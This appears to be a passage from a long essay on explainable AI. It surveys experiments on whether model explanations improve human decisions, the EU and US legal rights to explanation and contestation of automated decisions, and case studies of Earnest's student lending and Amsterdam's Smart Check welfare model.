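People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the explanations didn't add to this. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people were about 5 per cent more accurate with highlights when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the model less.

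The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. When a researcher picked the highlights by hand, 70 per cent of participants judging beer reviews found the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the display improved decisions.

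### Clinicians and biased models

Doctors might spot a bad explanation more easily than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each was assigned two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used most.

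Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. With one, it changed by this many percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs.

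With the biased models, the heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment did better at spotting a flaw, but they had studied machine learning and their task was to judge the model. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient and also work out what a bright patch over a bone implied about the advice.

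Specialists may gain little from a heatmap even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. Neither experiment took place during ordinary hospital work, where other things also affect how staff use a model.

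### Written rationales

Language models can now generate explanations of their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but researchers can still test how they affect readers.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. GPT-5.1 advised them using photographs and technical details, and its advice was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Half of the participants also saw short written rationales.

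The rationales raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. There was no sign that they helped people to recognise errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without rationales and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. Overall accuracy still rose from about 62 to 65 per cent because most of the advice was right, but someone who agreed with the model every time would have scored 75 per cent.

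The experiment also tested a display with separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. With these verdicts, people followed correct advice more often, by about 5 percentage points, but overrode wrong advice less often, 35.8 per cent of the time instead of 41.9. The verdicts changed people's behaviour only when the two agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

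In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a rationale for it written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but they followed the model more often when they saw neutral rationales than when they saw none.

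In an exploratory analysis, people shown only the prediction followed correct advice more often than wrong advice. Adding rationales made them follow both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong advice, which may explain why accuracy had not improved. The extremely persuasive style slowed people down and made them follow the model less often than the neutral style did, possibly because they found it unconvincing.

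There is less evidence on how written rationales affect professionals. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which readers took detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 as a sign of competence and deferred to wrong recommendations.

Mishra and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing how the model works, but this doesn't protect them from a wrong answer with a coherent explanation.

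### Averages across studies

In Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), people performed better with a model and explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with a model that gave no explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), it also found no significant improvement from explanations.

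The design of a study can make explanations look more helpful than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. Participants could only gain by agreeing with the advice more often, so the result doesn't show how explanations affect people's decisions when the model is wrong.

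Most of this research is also about people with no special knowledge of the task. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and about a third used simulated advice instead of a real model. Experts may know enough to see that an explanation makes no sense. They also have more at stake than someone paid a few pounds to rate beer reviews, so they have more reason to check the advice.

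Higher stakes may not be enough to make people catch a model's errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of imaginary creatures. One group learned that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus for mistakes. When given the model's advice, this group took longer to decide than the other group but accepted more of the wrong advice. The experiment was small and didn't include explanations, but it gives some reason to doubt that people will catch more errors just because they try harder.

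### When explanations help

People weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who checks an email to their boss more carefully than a judgment about the mood of a tweet. An explanation can make people more likely to check advice by reducing the effort required. If a model recommends refusing a loan because the income on the form doesn't match the payslip, the loan officer can compare the two figures in seconds. An attribution of "debts: −0.10" gives the officer nothing to compare. The note about the unusual apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment probably helped in a similar way, by directing people to something they could judge for themselves.

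The review by Raees and Papangelis is consistent with this. It lists feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance, but explanations in the form of a deduction as helpful. The reviewers also found benefits from cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they can accept the advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues point out that this reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

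Guo and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much an explanation could help. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. Let R(V) be this person's average score when given the information V. If X is the case's inputs, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation calculated from the two, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

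The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation, because it contains no information that wasn't already in the inputs and the prediction. It can only help real people, who don't get everything they could out of the information in front of them. Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- **Theoretical value:** how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the inputs than without any information about the case.
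- **Complementary value:** how much of that information is missing from the decisions people already make without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value:** how much people's decisions actually improve when they get the explanation.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and an ideal reader of the applications would be right 80 per cent of the time. The 30-point difference is the theoretical value. If loan officers are already right 78 per cent of the time, no explanation based on those applications can add more than 2 points. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, an explanation could add up to 20 points, and one that raises their accuracy to 65 per cent has a behavioural value of 5 points.

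Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, the effects on accuracy for beer and book reviews ranged from −2 points to +1. The difference makes sense, because people are bad at spotting fake reviews but can easily tell whether someone liked a beer. The explanations on their own contained roughly 26 to 39 per cent of the useful information missing from people's unaided decisions about the hotel reviews, but almost none of it for the beer and book reviews.

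However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have depended little on which words LIME selected. Highlights of any kind might make people read more closely, or be more willing to accept the advice of a model that was much better at the task than they were.

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only if they let people verify the advice. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can be useful without revealing the right answer. For example, a doctor who learns that a model is often wrong has a reason to give more weight to what the patient said, which may not have been part of the model's input.

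Guo and colleagues also applied their method to a decision about whether to perform an invasive procedure, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The records contained enough information to improve on the best uninformed decision by about a quarter. But LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case each added little on its own to the decisions people would already make. No clinicians took part in this test, and the human decisions were inferred from radiology reports using a fixed rule. For real applications, they suggest first observing how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss.

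## Can an explanation help someone contest a decision, as the law intends?

Loan officers and doctors can overrule a model themselves, but a refused applicant has to persuade the bank to do it, which takes evidence that the refusal was wrong. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have given people rights to information about such decisions, partly so that people can challenge them.

### What the law requires

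| Provision | What the person can demand | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give their own view, and a way to contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment, and a review of it | Since 20 November 2026 |
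| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, but with a gap until December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific main reasons for a refusal of credit | Since the 1970s |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such decisions if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording these conditions while keeping the right to contest a decision.

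The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that recitals don't have the binding force of articles. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) lists what a lender might disclose: only that it used an AI system, the weight of each factor across all applicants, the reasons for one applicant's result, or the complete formula. An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the overall weights. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, wanted the reasons for the individual result as well.

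The Court of Justice has since settled some of these questions in two cases about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans, and lenders use its scores. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

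The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the court thought it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

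The Consumer Credit Directive applies more widely than Article 22. It requires an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Górski notes that the directive, like the GDPR, does not define the "logic" of the processing.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act, which include systems for credit scoring and hiring. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with the requirements for them, until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86 itself, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary,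 notes that dates the amendment does not specifically address still stand. On paper, people have therefore had the right in Article 86 since August 2026, but a company could argue that nobody can use it until the classification rules apply.

Even after December 2027, the act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The gap matters less for loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit scoring. No such directive covers job applicants, who must rely on the GDPR for now.

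The American duty is narrower but more concrete. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must name the main factors and can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. It doesn't have to explain how or why those factors counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an applicant refused because of a credit report can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

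### Recourse and contestation

The same counterfactual can support either recourse or contestation. Suppose a bank records an applicant's debt payments as 45 per cent of income and refuses a loan it would have granted at 38 per cent. If the recorded figure is correct, the applicant can pay off some debt and apply again. If the true figure was 38 per cent, the applicant can show that the bank made a mistake.

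Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse should change both the applicant's ability to repay and the bank's decision, while contestation should change only the decision, so that it matches the facts.

Huang and Grote add that the two aims usually call for different counterfactuals, because people mostly can't change the features that matter in a discrimination complaint. Recourse software that leaves out every counterfactual about age, because nobody can change their age, would withhold the ones a person needs to complain of age discrimination.

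They also distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote ask only for the first, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should make the bank reverse its decision. This explains much of the difference between the two papers' conclusions about post-hoc explanations.

### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

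Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds for a challenge by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. For example, something seems wrong if LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what such a conflict implies if the intuition is correct.

They hold the bank to its own standard, which is to lend to people whose chance of repaying exceeds some threshold τ. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment for people with the features x. The model supplies only an estimate of it, p̂, and the bank's file may contain incorrect features, x̃. The decision that the features justify and the bank's actual decision are therefore:

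- justified decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

An error can occur at four levels, from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative | The decision doesn't match whether this applicant would repay |
| Epistemic | The decision doesn't match what this applicant's true features justify |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision about some similar applicant is wrong |
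| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimate for some similar applicant is wrong |

Only the normative and epistemic levels concern the applicant's own decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict between a correct intuition and a counterfactual or an anchor establishes an error at the "somewhere contestable" level. A conflict with LIME establishes only that the model is somewhere inaccurate.

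Their counterexample for counterfactuals uses a single input between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals the input, and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should refuse everyone below 0.5. But the model's estimate rises and then falls:

- p̂(x) = 2x, if x is below 0.5
- p̂(x) = 2 − 2x, otherwise

The bank refuses a loan to an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.40. Approval begins just above 0.25, so the bank approves someone at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The applicant objects that people so similar should get the same decision. That is correct, but the bank should refuse both, so the error revealed by the counterfactual is the other person's approval.

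The same model also makes the opposite mistake. An applicant at 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.74 gets 0.52 and receives the loan. The estimates and the distance between the two people are the same as before, but here the refusal is wrong, because both deserve approval. The applicant at 0.8 might notice that a lower value would have secured the loan, which makes no sense if higher values are better. One of the two decisions must then be wrong, but the applicant can't show which without knowing the true chances of repayment.

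LIME can describe the model correctly and still not help someone challenge a decision. At an input of 0.6, LIME's slope is −2, although the true chance of repayment rises with the input. The model is wrong about that trend, but it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant. The theorem also requires LIME's line to fit the model well. The line's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of the suspicious input's term, since otherwise the wrong sign might come from a poor fit. For SHAP, Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that a conflict shows even that the model is inaccurate nearby, because SHAP depends heavily on outputs for distant cases.

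Such conflicts do occur in models trained on real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight. The tree classified only 68 per cent of the test cases correctly. Since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. The tree was badly overfitted, and a lender's tested model should produce fewer such conflicts.

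The intuition may also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Very high incomes can come with irregular cash flow, so earning even more might sometimes lower the chance of repayment.

These results rule out a proof that the decision is wrong, but an error in a similar case may still make a mistake in the applicant's own case more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such an error as a starting point for a challenge, but they consider it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

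### Better evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other grounds for a challenge: disagreement among equally good models, incorrect data, and facts that the bank overlooked.

Suppose a bank could have trained 100 models that fit its data and its knowledge of lending equally well. Its actual model refused an applicant, but 30 of the 100 would have approved the loan. If approval is the justified decision, 70 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if refusal is justified, 30 are. Either way, at least 30 per cent are wrong. In general:

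chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The theorem assumes that the bank's model is, in effect, a random draw from the same selection process as the others, and that the applicant's data are correct. A bank with a good reason to prefer its own model could reject the argument. The estimate also tends to be too low when the sample is small. If 30 per cent of all possible models would approve, a sample of two gives an average estimate of 21 per cent, and a sample of one always gives zero.

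The 30 per cent is the minimum rate at which the bank's way of choosing models leads to a wrong decision about this applicant, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The chosen model has already refused the loan, and if that refusal is justified, the errors belong to the 30 models that would have approved it. The figure therefore shows that the outcome depended on choices such as a random seed, which is a good reason to review the application but a weaker reason to grant the loan. Even a figure of zero would not prove the refusal right, because all the models may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

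Incorrect data give the applicant a more direct argument. If the bank's file lists debt payments as 45 per cent of income and the applicant can prove that the true figure is 38 per cent, correcting it raises the model's score from 0.61 to 0.71. That is above the threshold of 0.70, so the bank should grant the loan. The theorem behind this argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it gets correct data. A bank can hardly deny that without questioning its own model. But an applicant who also argues from multiplicity is questioning the model, so the two arguments are hard to combine.

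Applicants cannot see many errors in their files, such as an outdated job, a duplicate entry in the credit history, or a court judgment against somebody with the same name. A counterfactual helps them find an error only if it happens to mention the incorrect feature. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant whose file overstates her debt-to-income ratio. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her what ratio would have been acceptable, but not if it told her about some other feature. They conclude that showing her the file would be easier and more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see their data and make a limited number of queries to the model, to find out whether correcting an error would change the decision.

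Overlooked facts are those for which the model has no input. A student whom a program flags for cheating might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of using all the available evidence. They support it with a theorem that, on average, decisions based on more features contain no more errors than decisions based on fewer, provided the estimates are the best possible for each set of features.

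However, this holds for the number of errors only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and 200 applicants each have a 75 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 50 default. Suppose the bank instead learns before deciding that 100 of them have an 85 per cent chance and the other 100 have a 65 per cent chance. It now refuses the second group, 65 of whom would have repaid, while 15 of the first group default. The number of errors rises from 50 to 80.

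The principle still holds if the errors are weighted by their cost. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense for a bank that loses 7 units on a default for every 3 it gains from a good loan. The errors then cost 350 units without the new facts (50 × 7) and 300 with them (15 × 7 + 65 × 3). New facts therefore help the bank on average, but they can lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it makes enough difference to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants will also mainly submit facts that favour them, while the theorem assumes that the bank knows the extra features for everyone.

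Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle people to submit new facts, access their data and receive information about multiplicity. The GDPR's right to express a view could cover the first. Under Recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors, which could support the other two. The claim about multiplicity seems the least secure, since it rests on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a non-binding recital. Providing that information would also be expensive, because the bank would have to train many models that all met its standards for fairness. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for a decision-maker to automate decisions at all if it can't support people who want to contest them.

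### What counterfactuals can still do

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by showing which factors had mattered. Huang and Grote defend part of this claim. Counterfactuals are easy to produce without examining the model's internal workings, and people without technical training understand them.

Counterfactual explanations are most useful in cases of discrimination. If the counterfactual "you would have been offered an interview if you had been white" is true, the applicant has a strong complaint without having to show that the model misjudged anyone's ability. The theorems by Freiesleben and colleagues don't count against this use, because the researchers deliberately set aside objections to a decision's fairness and considered only its accuracy.

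A counterfactual may still be only part of what someone needs to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Behm would need to know that a better test result would have led to an interview, but he would also have to show that his disorder had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs could help him show that it was irrelevant. Another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

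Finding the right counterfactual is harder than understanding it. Software that looks for the smallest change might tell an applicant that one more year of experience would have been enough, when it could be equally true that they would have got the job if they had been white. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about an inadmissible feature, whether or not it is the smallest change. Combinations of features also need checking, because being a white man might have led to an interview even if being white or being a man would have made no difference separately. Three yes-or-no features produce seven combinations to check, and ten produce 1,023.

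Counterfactuals can also help people work out which overlooked facts are relevant. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet, and his diagnosis suggests that the usual reason doesn't apply to him. He needs both pieces of information, and some medical knowledge to connect them.

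For this reason, Huang and Grote propose that people should choose their own counterfactuals and test several on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field, the law and the model. Without that help, someone in Behm's position might not realise the personality test was worth asking about. The number of queries would have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Case workers also cost money, so Huang and Grote warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works by itself.

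Their lower standard of evidence would also allow some reviews that only confirm the refusal. The applicant at 0.2 in the counterexample might obtain one by pointing to the approval at 0.26. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many wrong refusals reviews under this standard would correct, which neither paper measured.

### Giving a justification instead

Górski argues that consumers should be given a justification for a decision rather than a technical explanation of how it was reached. A judge justifies a verdict by setting out the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that leads from them to the verdict, and isn't expected to describe their neural activity or how their mind wandered during the hearing. In Górski's view, a bank should justify its decisions in the same way, using the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual terms.

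Górski compares the credit model to an expert witness. A court may follow an expert's opinion, but it can't justify its verdict merely by stating that the expert reached that conclusion. Likewise, a bank that follows a credit score owes the applicant a justification beyond the score itself. He also cites his earlier research, in which lawyers weren't sure what to make of texts with the influential passages highlighted. That is some evidence that even educated people find such output unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that a justification would help them contest decisions more successfully.

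A justification, unlike an attribution score, gives the applicant claims to dispute. If the bank writes that it doesn't lend to people whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income, the applicant can check the figure, ask where the limit comes from, or argue for an exception.

But the comparison with courts is weak in one respect. A judge's reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a verdict they don't support. A bank could let its model decide and then write a plausible justification unrelated to the model's output. If the applicant refuted it, the bank could find another reason and leave the refusal in place. A justification therefore protects the applicant only if the bank has to reconsider when its reasons fail, and somebody still has to check whether those reasons match how the bank actually decides.

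### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues object to relying on post-hoc explanations at all when those giving and receiving them have opposing interests. They contrast this with cooperative settings, such as a company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, where both sides want the most helpful explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to provide one that is hard to contest.

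The law's aims depend on the explanation being correct, since a false one would not help anybody to contest a decision or do better next time. Opposing interests would not defeat these aims if there were a truth to test the explanation against, as there is in court when a witness may want to mislead. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output. Different methods give different attributions, each defensible, so an applicant who receives one can't show that the bank should have given another. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately.

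Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who tests an explanation can usually check only whether it is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to check more would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly. They conclude that lawmakers should say what they want explanations to achieve and consider whether other methods would achieve it better.

This argument is strongest against attributions. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by submitting the altered application. But the bank still chooses which counterfactual to provide, which is why Huang and Grote want the applicant to choose. The argument also applies to the multiplicity figure, because the bank trains the alternative models. Freiesleben and colleagues call for a random sample of models, built without regard to the applicant's features, but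 they leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

The procedure for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help, since it requires the disputed information to be submitted to an authority or a court. Whether that leads to a real test of the model depends on what the company has to hand over and on the authority's expertise. Applicants depend less on the bank's cooperation when they challenge incorrect data or point out overlooked facts. Once they can see their file, they can respond with evidence that didn't come from the bank, such as a payslip or an employment contract.

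## What does an attribution leave out of a real decision system?

An attribution takes the model and its inputs as given. If a bank's file overstates an applicant's debts, SHAP correctly divides up a score computed from the wrong figure. Many other errors can enter a decision outside the model.

### The steps around the score

A loan decision involves at least eight steps:

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
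|---|---|---|
| Target | The bank decides to predict defaults within two years | Some "defaults" are people who paid late but in full |
| Data | It collects its past loans | Nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid |
| Labels | Staff record how each loan ended | A disputed payment goes down as a default |
| Training | An algorithm fits the model | The model picks up a pattern that holds only in these data |
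| Inputs | Software retrieves the applicant's file | The debt figure is out of date |
| Score | The model returns 0.61 | The score is wrong for this applicant |
| Threshold | The bank refuses everyone below 0.70 | The cut-off no longer suits the people who apply |
| Action | A loan officer confirms or overrides the result | Officers make exceptions for some applicants only |

An attribution describes only how the inputs lead to the score. If the bank raises its threshold, an approval can become a refusal, but the attribution for debts stays at −0.10.

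Errors in the target, data or labels change the model, but an attribution doesn't identify them. Suppose one bank trains a model to predict repayment, while another trains a model to predict whether its loan officers would approve the application. If those officers distrusted people with new jobs, the second model will give such people low scores even if they usually repay. Both banks might report an attribution of −0.02 for a short time in the job, but the number reflects past defaults at the first bank and past opinions at the second. An auditor can tell the difference only by finding out what the training data recorded as the outcome.

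### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025, the American student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes alleged faults at almost every step of the company's lending. Earnest denies the allegations.

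Applications went through up to three stages, and only the last produced a risk score. The earlier stages included "knockout rules", fixed conditions that led to automatic refusal. Until June 2023, one of these rules refused non-citizens who didn't have a green card, before anyone had assessed whether they could repay. An attribution of the risk score could not explain these refusals, because the applicants never received a score.

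Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Employees chose its inputs and weights by hand, and until September 2017 one input was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An attribution could have shown an applicant that the college had lowered the score. Finding the difference between groups requires comparing results across many applicants, and Earnest allegedly never ran such a test.

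Underwriters could also overrule the model. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters made them at their discretion and had no set way to record them. For example, they could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal chats, they discussed their biases and were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. A faithful explanation of the newer model would present the underwriters' habits as reasons for refusing credit.

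Even a correct attribution might not have reached the applicant. Earnest employees who refused a loan chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked some of the educational inputs that the models used, so employees chose another available reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the loan, without any insight into the lending model.

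The allegations rest on internal chats, policies that employees didn't follow, and the mismatch between the menu and the models' inputs. An explanation of a single score would have revealed little of this.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more ineligible applicants among them. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a wrong flag had serious consequences even though the application wasn't automatically refused.

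Amsterdam had an unusually good explanation of its welfare fraud model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' journalistic investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes the model as an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up separate contributions from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, so developers can inspect each input's contribution directly. Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly recorded gender or racial background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. In the Dutch register of algorithms, the city told the public that the model had learned from historical data and that an employee checked its results.

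The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" had been partly subjective. These cases made up more than half of the training data, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits.

A model can produce many false alarms when few applications deserve investigation. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and 30 per cent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it flags 300 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 42 correctly and 279 wrongly. The share of wrong flags rises from a third to 87 per cent, although each application's score and the contributions to it are unchanged.

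The city tested the model on recent applications, with experts investigating the flagged ones again. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but when the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It could not have made that choice from a list of input contributions.

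The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups.

From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations mostly increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, which would account for the extra investigations, but found the reversal harder to explain.

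The follow-up investigations exposed these failures by showing which flags had been wrong, so the city could count the errors for each group. Lighthouse Reports could examine the results because the city disclosed its code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

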